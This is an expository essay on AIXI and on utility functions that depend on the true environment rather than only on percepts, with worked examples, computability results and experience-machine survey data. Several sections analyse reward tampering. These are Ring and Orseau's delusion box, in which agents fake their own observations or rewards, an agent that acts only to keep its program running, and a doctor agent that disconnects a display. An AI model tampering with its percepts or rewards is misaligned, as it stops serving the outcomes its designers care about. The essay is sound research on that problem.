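# Utility functions that depend on the true environment and not only on what the agent perceives

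## The formal setting: an agent, its percepts and an unknown environment

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an ideal agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Most formal models of an ideal agent define an outcome as the record of what the agent did and perceived, so two worlds that look the same to the agent have the same utility, however much they differ elsewhere. If the utility function depends on the true environment, its value can also change with facts that the agent never perceives.

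People often care about things they will never perceive. Someone whose friend emigrates to a place from which no news will ever come may still want the friend to be well, and may give something up for the friend's sake. Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, raised the general question of whether a formal agent can care in this way in a list of open problems about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Wyeth calls an agent non-solipsistic if it cares about the world beyond its own actions and percepts, and proposes giving its utility function the true environment as an extra argument. Here, an agent cares about something if its utility varies with that thing, which implies nothing about feelings.

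### The interaction loop

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. At each time step t, the agent emits an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which is whatever the agent receives at that step. In AIXI, a percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₜ. The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite, and rewards usually lie between 0 and 1. The history h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ.

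Two rules determine how a history grows. The agent's policy, π, maps each history to the next action. An environment, ν, maps each history and the action that follows it to probabilities for the next percept, written ν(e | ha). Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of a whole run of percepts:

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = ν(e₁ | a₁) × ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) × … × ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ)

The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which an environment assigns no probabilities. A percept can depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. The letter μ stands for the true environment and ν for any candidate environment.

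Hutter also models the agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read. A hidden event is one that happens in the environment but never shows in the percepts. The friend's later life is an example if no news of it ever arrives. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and interacts with it through a screen and some buttons.

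For a small example, take an agent that lives for two steps and has one parcel to dispose of at each. It can send the parcel to the distant friend (s) or keep it (k). Keeping always brings the percept G, the use of the goods, with reward 1/5. Sending brings either L, a letter of thanks, with reward 1, or N, nothing, with reward 0. There are two candidate environments. In ν₁ the post works, and each parcel brings a letter with probability 1/2. In ν₂ nothing ever comes back. Suppose the agent sends both parcels and receives first nothing, then a letter. The history is sNsL, and the two candidates give its percepts these probabilities:

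ν₁(NL ‖ ss) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and ν₂(NL ‖ ss) = 1 × 0 = 0

For the history sNsN the figures are 1/4 and 1.

### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI does not know μ. It begins with a list of candidates that contains every environment whose percepts can be generated by a program that may read the results of fair coin flips as it runs. The theory assumes that μ is on the list. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call this assumption rather weak because the list is so large.

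Each candidate ν then receives a weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a candidate that takes 20 bits to specify starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10. This weighting is a numerical version of Occam's razor. Program lengths depend on the programming language, so one has to fix a reference machine first, and AIXI's behaviour depends slightly on which one.

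The weighted sum of all the candidates is the universal mixture ξ, which serves as AIXI's belief distribution:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), summing over all candidates ν

To predict the next percept, one divides the mixture's probability for the longer run of percepts by its probability for the run so far. The same prediction comes out if one keeps the candidates apart and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. After a history h the weight of ν is

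w(ν | h) = w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) / ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an update after each percept that multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability the candidate gave that percept and divides it by the probability the mixture gave it. A candidate loses weight if it gave the percept a lower probability than the mixture did, and its weight drops to zero if it gave the percept zero probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares the agent to an ideal scientist who starts by admitting every possible world and narrows the class as data come in.

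In the parcel example, suppose ν₁ and ν₂ are the only candidates and ν₂ is one bit simpler. The weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 1/3 for ν₁ and 2/3 for ν₂. A first parcel therefore brings a letter with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If nothing comes, the weight of ν₁ falls to 1/5. If a letter comes, ν₁ is the only candidate left.

What remains is the choice. AIXI is the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards over the agent's lifetime, with expectations taken under ξ. For an infinite lifetime, discount factors shrink later rewards so that the sum stays finite. With a finite lifetime of m steps one can calculate the best policy backwards from the end. Let V(h) be the highest reward sum that the agent can still expect after history h, and let r(e) be the reward contained in percept e. Then V(h) = 0 once all m steps are over, and before that

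V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | ha) × [r(e) + V(hae)]

AIXI takes an action a that attains the maximum. Maximising and averaging alternate because the agent will choose its later actions based on percepts it has not yet received.

With two parcels the calculation is short. After a letter, sending the second parcel is worth 1/2 and keeping it 1/5, so the agent sends. After silence, sending is worth only 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10, so the agent keeps. Sending the first parcel is therefore worth

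1/6 × (1 + 1/2) + 5/6 × (0 + 1/5) = 5/12

If the agent keeps the first parcel, it learns nothing about the post, and its best continuation is to keep the second one too. That gives a total of 2/5, slightly less than the 5/12 for sending the first. So AIXI sends the first parcel, even though the expected reward at that step is 1/6, compared with 1/5 for keeping it. The gain from sending comes entirely from letters, and the calculation does not include whether the friend has any use for the parcel.

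*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) writes the mixture in a second way, as a sum over deterministic programs. Each program q acts as the world, taking the agent's actions a₁…aₘ as input and printing percepts e₁…eₘ. It has weight 2^(−length of q), and the probability of a sequence of percepts is the total weight of the programs that print exactly that sequence. The sum needs no separate terms for noisy environments, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. The two versions of ξ agree up to a constant factor, but the first sums over environments ν and the second over programs q. An environment is a pattern of input and output, and many different programs can have the same pattern. This difference hardly matters for forecasting percepts.

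AIXI's reward sum depends only on the history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise AIXI by replacing this sum with a broader class of functions u(h). A utility function that takes only the history is a history utility. A function u(μ, h), which also takes the true environment, is an environment utility, and a function U(q, a), which takes the program running the world and the agent's actions, is a program utility.

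### Candidates that stop producing percepts

A program on AIXI's list may halt after a few percepts, or fall into a loop and never print another. Its probabilities for the next percept then add up to less than 1. For this reason the candidates are semimeasures, probability assignments whose parts may sum to less than the whole. For every history and every next action, a candidate satisfies

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ Σ ν(e₁…eₜeₜ₊₁ ‖ a₁…aₜaₜ₊₁), summing over the possible next percepts eₜ₊₁

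If the two sides are always equal and the probabilities start from 1, ν is a measure, meaning an ordinary probability distribution. Any gap between the two sides is the semimeasure loss at that point.

Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance* gives a simple example of a defective semimeasure, in which the percepts are bits and there are no actions. The semimeasure assigns 1 to the empty string and 2^(−n−1) to the event that the sequence begins with a given string of n bits, for n ≥ 1. The sequence therefore begins with 0 with probability 1/4 and with 1 with probability 1/4, so half of the probability is lost before the first bit. No more is lost after that. For example, 00 and 01 have probability 1/8 each, which adds up to the 1/4 for 0. One machine that behaves like this tosses a coin at the start. On heads it loops forever without printing anything, and on tails it prints the results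 of further tosses without end.

The missing half is open to interpretation. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, read it as a chance of death, since an agent that receives no further percept has no further history to act on and the interaction is over. They state the loss relative to the history so far, so it is the probability that no next percept arrives. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. They offer another reading, in which the candidate has merely stopped making predictions and the loss measures the agent's ignorance of what comes next. The two readings lead to the same values if the task is only to add up non-negative rewards and zero is a possible reward, but they can give different values once a utility function has to rate histories that break off.

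No algorithm can remove all the defective programs from the list, because it would have to determine whether any given program will go on printing percepts forever. A method for doing that would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve this problem. AIXI's list therefore includes the defective programs as well as the sound ones.

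### Four notions of computability

The halting problem is also a good example for classifying functions by how closely a computer can approximate them. Let H(p) be 1 if program p eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever.

A function is computable if some algorithm, given an input and a desired accuracy, stops and returns a value at least that accurate. Whether the program p halts within a million steps is computable, because an algorithm can run p for that many steps and check, but H is not computable.

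H is, however, lower semicomputable, which means that an algorithm can approximate it from below with guesses that never decrease and that converge to the right value, though there may be no way to tell how large the remaining error is. The algorithm runs p and outputs 0 while p is running. If p halts, the output changes to 1 and stays there. If p never halts, the output stays 0, but no amount of waiting can establish that it will.

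An upper semicomputable function can be approximated from above, by computable guesses that never rise and that converge to its value. Examples are the function 1 − H(p), which is 1 when p runs forever, and Kolmogorov complexity K, which Hutter describes as approximable only from above. We can approximate K by running all programs in parallel and keeping the length of the shortest one that has printed the target so far, though a shorter one may always turn up later. As the estimate of K falls, the estimate of 2^(−K) rises, so the weights 2^(−K) are lower semicomputable. A function that is both lower and upper semicomputable is computable, because we can run both approximations until the gap between them is small enough.

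The widest of the four classes, the limit computable functions, requires only that the guesses converge, and they may rise and fall on the way. One example is the difference H(p) − H(p′) for two programs p and p′. The guess begins at 0, rises by 1 if p halts and falls by 1 if p′ halts, so it changes at most twice and then stays correct. An approximation that only rises or only falls would not work for every pair of programs. If p never halts, the difference is −H(p′), and approximating that from below would make H computable. So would approximating the difference from above when p′ never halts, since it is then H(p). Leike and Hutter compare a limit computation to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any point to get a preliminary answer. That answer is close to the truth if the algorithm has run long enough, but nobody can tell whether it has. No ordinary machine can compute functions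 outside this class, even in the limit. Computing them requires some form of halting oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly answers questions such as "does p halt?"

AIXI's candidates are the lower semicomputable environments. A program that reads coin flips gives rise to one. For any given percepts, we can run the program for n steps on every possible sequence of flips and add up the probabilities of the sequences on which it has already printed those percepts. This total never decreases as n grows. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), records that every lower semicomputable semimeasure over sequences also comes from such a program. A computer can therefore list all of these semimeasures by listing the programs.

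The mixture ξ is a sum of products of quantities that a computer can approximate from below, so ξ is itself lower semicomputable. The probability ξ(e | ha) of the next percept is a ratio. The approximations to its numerator and denominator only increase, but the approximation to the ratio can rise or fall, so the ratio is limit computable but in general not lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, which chooses the best action according to ξ, is not even limit computable when it has an infinite horizon and uses Hutter's original definition of value.

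## Caring about percepts and caring about the world

AIXI's utility is reward-based, which means it uses only the reward r from each percept. Changing every camera image in the history but not the rewards would leave the total the same. A history utility can also use the camera images and the agent's own actions. For example, it might count the parcels sent and ignore rewards altogether.

Both kinds are solipsistic in the sense of Wyeth's *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations*, because the history h alone determines the utility. Suppose that in one environment the distant friend unpacks the parcel and writes a thank-you letter, and in another a postal clerk steals the parcel and forges the letter. The history sL can occur in both environments, and any function u(h) gives it the same utility in both. A non-solipsistic utility function must rate at least one history differently in two environments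 where that history can occur.

Wyeth's term is about values, whereas solipsism in philosophy usually means the belief that only one's own mind exists. AIXI may be almost certain that it shares the world with billions of people, predict what they will do, and help them whenever helping brings reward. But what happens to them affects its utility only through its percepts.

Selfishness is different from caring only about percepts. An agent whose history utility counts letters of thanks might spend its whole life giving parcels away. A vain person who wants others to admire them behind their back is selfish, but no function of that person's history can represent this wish, because the admiration is a hidden event.

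*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2018) defines utility on sequences of perceptions. De Blanc concedes that this may be the paper's most philosophically questionable assumption, and compares it to assuming that a person cares about "his or her perception of his or her family and friends" and not about the people themselves. If an agent's perceptions are accurate, it will mostly act the same way whether it cares about those perceptions or about the world. Its actions will differ when it can get favorable perceptions that don't match the world.

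### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give a formal model of an agent that can do this. They split the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", which sits between the inner environment and the agent. Each action has two parts: a program dₜ for the box to run, and an ordinary action for the inner environment. The inner environment returns an output xₜ, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

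eₜ = dₜ(xₜ)

At the start, the program passes every output on unchanged. The agent does not know that its actions have two parts and has to find out by exploring. P(DB) is the probability it currently gives to the existence of a box. From outside, the box and the inner environment together form an ordinary environment, so the model keeps AIXI's division between agent and world.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in their utility functions and in how they weight future steps.

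| Agent | Utility after history h | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | Replaces each reward with 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations first satisfy a fixed goal, otherwise 0 | Prints the shortest run of observations that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest percept, otherwise 0 | Prints a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior weight of all programs consistent with h | No constant use |

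For the reward-seeking agent, we can measure the value of a plan by its average reward per step, which is at most 1. Let r̄ be the average it expects from honest work in a world that contains a box. Setting the box to print a reward of 1 is worth at least P(DB), because the agent gets the full reward if the box exists. Honest work is worth at most P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) × 1, which allows for the maximum reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

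P(DB) > P(DB) × r̄ + 1 − P(DB), which rearranges to P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 1/2 on average, as sending parcels does when the post works, the threshold is 2/3. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. The threshold stays below 1 whenever honest work earns less than the maximum, so an agent that is confident enough that the box exists will always switch to it. The agent may also switch earlier, because the calculation makes assumptions that favor honest work. If honest work earns 1/2 whether or not there is a box, and trying to use a box that does not exist earns nothing, the agent switches as soon as P(DB) exceeds 1/2.

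The goal-seeking agent can switch to the box on much weaker evidence. Its utility halves with each step of delay, so if reaching the goal takes n faked observations or l steps of real work, the agent uses the box once P(DB) > 2^(n−l), if not sooner. For n = 3 and l = 10, the threshold is 1/128, or less than 1%.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves to the world to fake their observations. The reward-seeking agent only needs to overwrite the reward and can still observe everything else. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason and take in information. They also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's program, where it may need that information. In the simplified case they analyse, the only possible replacement is a program that always receives zero reward. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose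 only aim is to keep its original program running.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate programs as possible, and the box helps little with this. The agent chose the box's program, so faked percepts can at most confirm that the box exists. To learn which of the worlds with a box it lives in, the agent needs the inner environment's unaltered output. Ring and Orseau conclude that only this agent behaves as its designers intended.

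A knowledge-seeking agent's utility is still a function of the history, so the agent is solipsistic in Wyeth's sense. It values a plague and a cure equally if they are equally informative. An agent can therefore avoid the delusion box without caring about anyone in the outside world.

Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and do not claim complete proofs. For the agents that use the box, they assume that exploration has already made P(DB) high enough. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers an optimal version that already knows the true environment, and it rules out only consistent use of the box. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly but do not prove it.

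### Why it is not enough to include the actions

The goal-seeking agent's utility depends only on its observations. The history also contains the agent's actions, including its instructions to the box, so an obvious fix is to assign zero utility to histories in which the agent tampers with its percepts. In the parcel example, we could add an action b that makes the box print a letter. A reward-based utility assigns 1 to the history bL, but a history utility can assign 1 to sL and 0 to bL, which removes the motive for choosing b.

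The repair works only if the designers know what b does in every environment the agent might be in. To the agent, an action is a symbol written on a tape, and its consequences depend on the environment. The same b might build a delusion box in one environment and post a parcel in another. Similarly, s might reach the friend or the clerk who forges letters.

The "Save the princess" scenario shows how this can go wrong without any tampering. Designers want an agent to rescue a princess, so they give high utility to the sequences of actions and observations that they associate with a heroic rescue. But the agent is much more likely to produce such a sequence by playing Super Mario, a video game in which the player rescues a princess. Playing the game maximises the function the agent was given, because a history utility assigns the same utilities in every environment, even though the designers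 chose them with only one in mind.

Wyeth raises the same worry and poses it as an open problem. An agent with a history utility might choose histories that are good in most environments but bad in the true one, and so be misled by "deceptively tempting percepts". Wyeth expects that access to a simulator for each candidate environment would help, and asks for a proof.

Suppose the designers could check, for each candidate environment, whether b counts as tampering there, and set the utility to zero in just those cases. The utility would then depend on the environment as well as the history, and the agent would choose b only if b seemed likely enough to be honest and useful. The agent could still be wrong, because its only evidence is its percepts, but it would gain nothing by deceiving itself. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard gives a similar reply to the delusion box, arguing that the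 agent should infer a model of its environment and calculate utility from the model.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick posed a similar choice for humans in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his thought experiment, a machine stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank and gives them any experience they want, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, they believe it is all really happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. Many philosophers have treated this refusal as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it. If the objection succeeds, it also counts against any other theory on which only experiences matter.

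The experience machine argument infers from people's refusal to plug in that they value something besides experience, and then that something besides experience is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the second step as an inference to the best explanation, since a majority preference does not prove a claim about value. A utility function represents preferences, so the first step is the relevant one here.

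Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who preferred reality gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as the risk that the machine might break down.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people mainly want to keep the life they already have. In a 2010 survey, he told students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. Each version of the question went to 24 students (Weijers, 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*). Among students told nothing about their real life, 54% wanted to leave, compared with 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco and 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security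 prison.

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. When another version stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life the students knew, 59% chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith later put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, and 71% chose to stay. FORRT's *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one replication of De Brigard's main finding, a successful one by Cova and colleagues in 2018. De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) again appeals to status quo bias, along with risk aversion.

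The contrast between the 84% who chose reality in Nozick's version and the 13% who did in the prison version overstates the effect of status quo bias. Prison is also much less pleasant than the machine, so a hedonist would stay even without the bias. The version that gave no information about real life is a fairer comparison. A slight majority in that version chose to leave even though the status quo favoured staying, but the sample of 24 students makes this weak evidence.

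Weijers tried to remove status quo bias with a story about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. When asked what would be best for Boris himself, only about 45% of participants chose reality. Status quo bias explains only part of the roughly 40-point drop from Nozick's version. Weijers attributes 12 points to neutralising the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and the remaining 16 to reducing other irrelevant factors.

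Boris's life in the machine is also far more enjoyable than his real one. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) points out that someone can value reality and still give it up for enough pleasure. This would also explain why far more of De Brigard's students would leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy and gave it to 81 people recruited online, 73 of whom chose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

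The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection, replying that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two answers, and that only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. This is a good reply about the direction of the preference, but the study cannot show how strong the preference is, because even a slight leaning towards reality is enough to decide the answer when people give nothing up by choosing it.

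Status quo bias does not easily explain Rowland's result, since Boris has lived half his life each way. The surveys undermine the idea that most people would refuse the machine however much pleasure it offered, but a weaker version of Nozick's claim survives, that most people give some weight to something other than how their lives feel.

People who refuse an experience machine may do so partly because they value the actual people in their lives. In a newer survey by Weijers, 58% of 140 online participants in the United States turned down a machine that would give them enhanced versions of their favourite people. Another 101 participants read that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. Only 32% of this group turned the machine down. The imitations were equally good in both versions, so many of those who refused in the original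 version may have done so to keep their real relationships. A hedonist can reply that real life without family and friends would also be less happy, which makes the machine more attractive.

None of these surveys compares two lives with exactly the same experiences, but a 2006 thought experiment by the philosopher Roger Crisp does. One person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and loves other people. Another has the same experiences in a machine. If their histories are the same, a history utility has to rate the two lives equally, but most people seem to think the real life is better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that this judgement is partly moral, because only the real life benefits anyone else. Hedonism may therefore still be right about what is good for the person living the life. But someone who prefers the real life because it helps others cares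 about more than their own percepts, and no history utility can represent that preference.

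## Why a utility over histories is not explicit enough

We can compare the two lives in Crisp's thought experiment because we are told which one is real. An agent in the middle of its own life doesn't have this information. Its beliefs about the world come only from its history and the beliefs it started with.

This suggests a general objection to environment utilities. An agent that cares about a friend overseas can act on that concern only through its estimate of how the friend is doing, and the estimate is a function of the history. Its designers could therefore give each history a utility equal to the estimate, and the agent would behave in exactly the same way. If this works for every concern about the world, history utilities are enough.

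Wyeth concedes that one can read a history utility as the agent's expected valuation of the world given its percepts, but still wants the environment written into the function for three reasons. A bare u(h) does not show what the agent values, it gives no way to judge how computable those values are, and it has no connection to AIXI's beliefs about its environment.

### Rewriting concern for the world as a history utility

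Suppose the agent lives for m steps, its utilities are bounded, and no candidate environment stops producing percepts early. For a complete history h, let ν(h) be short for ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ), the probability that ν returns the percepts in h if the agent takes the actions in h. A deterministic policy π can produce only those histories in which every action is the one π prescribes. For an agent with prior weights w(ν) and environment utility u(ν, h), the expected value of π is

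V(π) = Σ w(ν) × ν(h) × u(ν, h), summing over all candidates ν and all histories h that π can produce

We can add up these terms in any order, so let us group them by history. Within the group for one history h, divide each product w(ν) × ν(h) by ξ(h), the mixture's probability for the same percepts. By Bayes' rule the result is the posterior weight w(ν | h). The group therefore adds up to ξ(h) × ū(h), where

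ū(h) = Σ w(ν | h) × u(ν, h), summing over all candidates ν

and the value of the policy becomes

V(π) = Σ ξ(h) × ū(h), summing over all histories h that π can produce

The induced history utility ū is the average of u over the candidate environments, weighted by the probability of each environment after h.

ū(h) does not depend on the policy π. The policy determines which histories can occur, but given a history, the posterior depends only on that history and the prior. Each policy therefore has the same expected value under the single function ū as under u, so an agent that maximises ū makes the same choices as one that maximises u. This also holds for policies that randomise, because the probabilities of the agent's own actions cancel in Bayes' rule. The argument still works if candidates can stop early, as long as the broken-off histories are counted as further outcomes, each with its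 own posterior weights.

Several authors have used this construction. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, averages over hidden states instead of candidate environments. Hibbard's agent finds the probabilistic program that best explains its history, and its designers define utility on pairs (h, z), where h is a history and z is a sequence of the program's internal states. The utility of h is then the sum of the utilities of these pairs, weighted by the probability of each z given h. As an everyday example, Hibbard cares about the happiness of some dogs that are out of sight, and judges it from a mental model in which they are probably in the kitchen and, since there is no noise, probably resting.

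*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa, though she will probably never see the result. Kosoy defines a perceived reward as the expected value of the unperceived reward given the history, and shows that replacing the unperceived reward with the perceived one leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes a similar point about agents whose rewards depend on their beliefs. A belief state summarises a history and contains no more information than it, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based one can.

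### A patient and a display

Suppose an artificial doctor has one patient, who is either well or ill, with prior probability 1/2 each. A display of the patient's condition reads "well" with probability 0.9 if the patient is well and 0.2 if the patient is ill. The doctor first either looks at the display or disconnects it, and a disconnected display always reads "well". The doctor then either treats the patient or leaves the patient alone, and never learns the outcome.

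In one candidate environment the patient is well, and in the other the patient is ill. The doctor's environment utility is 1 for treating an ill patient or leaving a well one alone, and 0 otherwise.

If the doctor looks and follows the reading, it decides correctly with probability 0.9 for a well patient and 0.8 for an ill one, so looking is worth 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.85. If it disconnects, it can only guess, which is worth 0.5.

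To get the induced history utility, we need the posterior after each reading. The probability that the patient is ill and the display reads "ill" is 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability that the patient is well and the display reads "ill" is 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05. After an "ill" reading, the patient is therefore ill with probability 0.4/0.45 = 8/9. After a "well" reading from a connected display, the patient is well with probability 0.45/0.55 = 9/11.

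| First action | Reading | Second action | Induced utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | "ill" | Treat | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Look | "ill" | Leave alone | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| Look | "well" | Treat | 2/11 ≈ 0.18 |
| Look | "well" | Leave alone | 9/11 ≈ 0.82 |
| Disconnect | "well" | Treat | 0.50 |
| Disconnect | "well" | Leave alone | 0.50 |

An agent that maximises the numbers in this table expects 0.45 × 8/9 + 0.55 × 9/11 = 0.85 from looking and 0.5 from disconnecting, as the original doctor does.

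An agent might instead have a utility of 1 whenever the display reads "well" and 0 whenever it reads "ill". Its expected utility is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.55 if it looks and 1 if it disconnects the display, so it chooses to disconnect. This is a small version of the delusion box. But the table is also a history utility, and an agent that uses it has no motive to disconnect anything. A history utility does not have to reward self-deception, so the case for the explicit form cannot rest on the delusion box alone.

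### What the numbers are about

The doctor's environment utility can be stated in one sentence as "treat the patient if and only if the patient is ill." The table contains six numbers, none of which refers to the patient's health. The same table could describe an agent that cares about the patient and starts with even odds that the patient is ill, or an agent that likes certain combinations of readings and buttons and has never considered whether there is a patient.

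With only six histories, a reader might still guess where the numbers came from. But two actions, two percepts and 20 steps give 4²⁰ histories, about a trillion, which is too many for anyone to inspect. The formula that averages u(ν, h) over the posterior may be a much shorter description of ū, but writing it down requires writing down the environment utility. Kosoy also notes that the transformation makes the reward function more complex, so a general-purpose learning algorithm that ignores how the function arose may need far more computation.

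It is also easy to show that some history utility leads to the right choices. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that if some deterministic policy reliably does what the designers want, there is a history-based reward function that gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In the paper's example, an agent has to bring diamonds to a goal area but can also tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. One reward function that solves the problem gives reward only if the agent goes one step up, then steps to the right, and then stops. To write this function, the designers must already know the right sequence of moves, and they could more easily program the moves directly.

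Environment utilities do not entirely avoid this difficulty, because every history utility is also an environment utility that ignores the environment. Kosoy observes that if rewards may depend on both the history and the environment, one can make any policy optimal under any prior. For this reason, Kosoy finds rewards that depend only on the state of the environment a better model of goal-directed behaviour. So adding the environment as an argument does not by itself restrict what an agent might do, but it does let designers state a concern for the patient directly.

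### How computable the values are

Wyeth's complaint about computability concerns what we can learn from u(h) when we do not know where it came from. With an environment utility, we can consider separately how hard it is to evaluate the outcome in a given environment and how hard it is to find out which environments are likely. The induced utility combines these two tasks, and combining them can itself make the function harder to compute.

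The cause is the division by ξ(h) in Bayes' rule. In the simplest case, u is 1 in a single candidate environment ν and 0 in all others. Then ū(h) is the posterior weight of ν, which is a ratio like AIXI's probability for the next percept, and estimates of it can rise and fall in the same way. Suppose the estimates so far are 0.008 for the numerator w(ν) × ν(h) and 0.010 for the denominator ξ(h), so the estimated posterior is 0.8. Then a program for a different environment prints the percepts in h and adds 0.006 to the denominator, and the estimated posterior drops to 0.5. Later, the estimate of the numerator grows by 0.004. The denominator grows by the same amount, and the estimated posterior rises to 0.012/0.020 = 0.6.

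No other procedure removes the problem in general. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for a predictor that takes no actions, where the ratio is the probability of a continuation given the sequence so far. Some induced utilities are exceptions. If u ignores the environment, for example, ū is the same function as u and is equally computable. But usually, because of the division, ū is not lower semicomputable even if u is.

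An agent can often choose well without dividing. Wyeth and Hutter find that Bayesian updating often breaks lower semicomputability, but they also show that after a given history the agent need only maximise an undivided total over the ways the history might continue. Dividing every option's total by the same positive number would not change the options' order. Similarly, the expected value of a policy under an environment utility is a sum of products w(ν) × ν(h) × u(ν, h), which involves no division. The extra difficulty comes from requiring a separate utility for each history, which an agent doesn't need in order to care about the world.

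### Values that change with beliefs

Suppose a survey shows that 90% of such patients are well, and the doctor's designers raise its prior for "well" from 0.5 to 0.9. The display works as before, and the doctor still wants to treat exactly the patients who are ill. But the probability that a patient is ill and the display reads "ill" is now 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability that a patient is well and the display reads "ill" is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The induced utility of treating after an "ill" reading therefore falls from 0.89 to 0.08/0.17 ≈ 0.47. The utility of leaving the patient alone rises from 0.11 to 0.53, which makes it the better choice.

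Someone who compared the old and new tables could not tell whether the doctor had learned something about patients or had come to care less about the ill ones. With u(ν, h) and w(ν) written separately, they could see that only the prior has changed.

The designers could also easily update the prior and forget to recalculate the table. The doctor would then rate looking at 0.17 × 8/9 + 0.83 × 9/11 ≈ 0.83 and disconnecting at 0.50, so it would give up as much as 0.33 of utility to see the display. But under the new prior, the reading is worthless for this decision, because the doctor should leave the patient alone whatever the display shows. Looking and disconnecting are both worth 0.90.

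This problem arises when the prior changes or when we compare agents with different priors. For example, AIXI's prior depends on the choice of reference machine, so two versions of AIXI with the same environment utility but different reference machines will generally have different induced utilities. Ordinary learning doesn't cause the problem, because ū(h) already includes everything the agent can infer from h.

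The induced utility also depends on correct updating. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) use the same kind of average for agents that cannot see the state of their world. They remark that such an agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states", but argue that this does no harm as long as the agent updates its beliefs with a correct model, because the beliefs then match the true probabilities.

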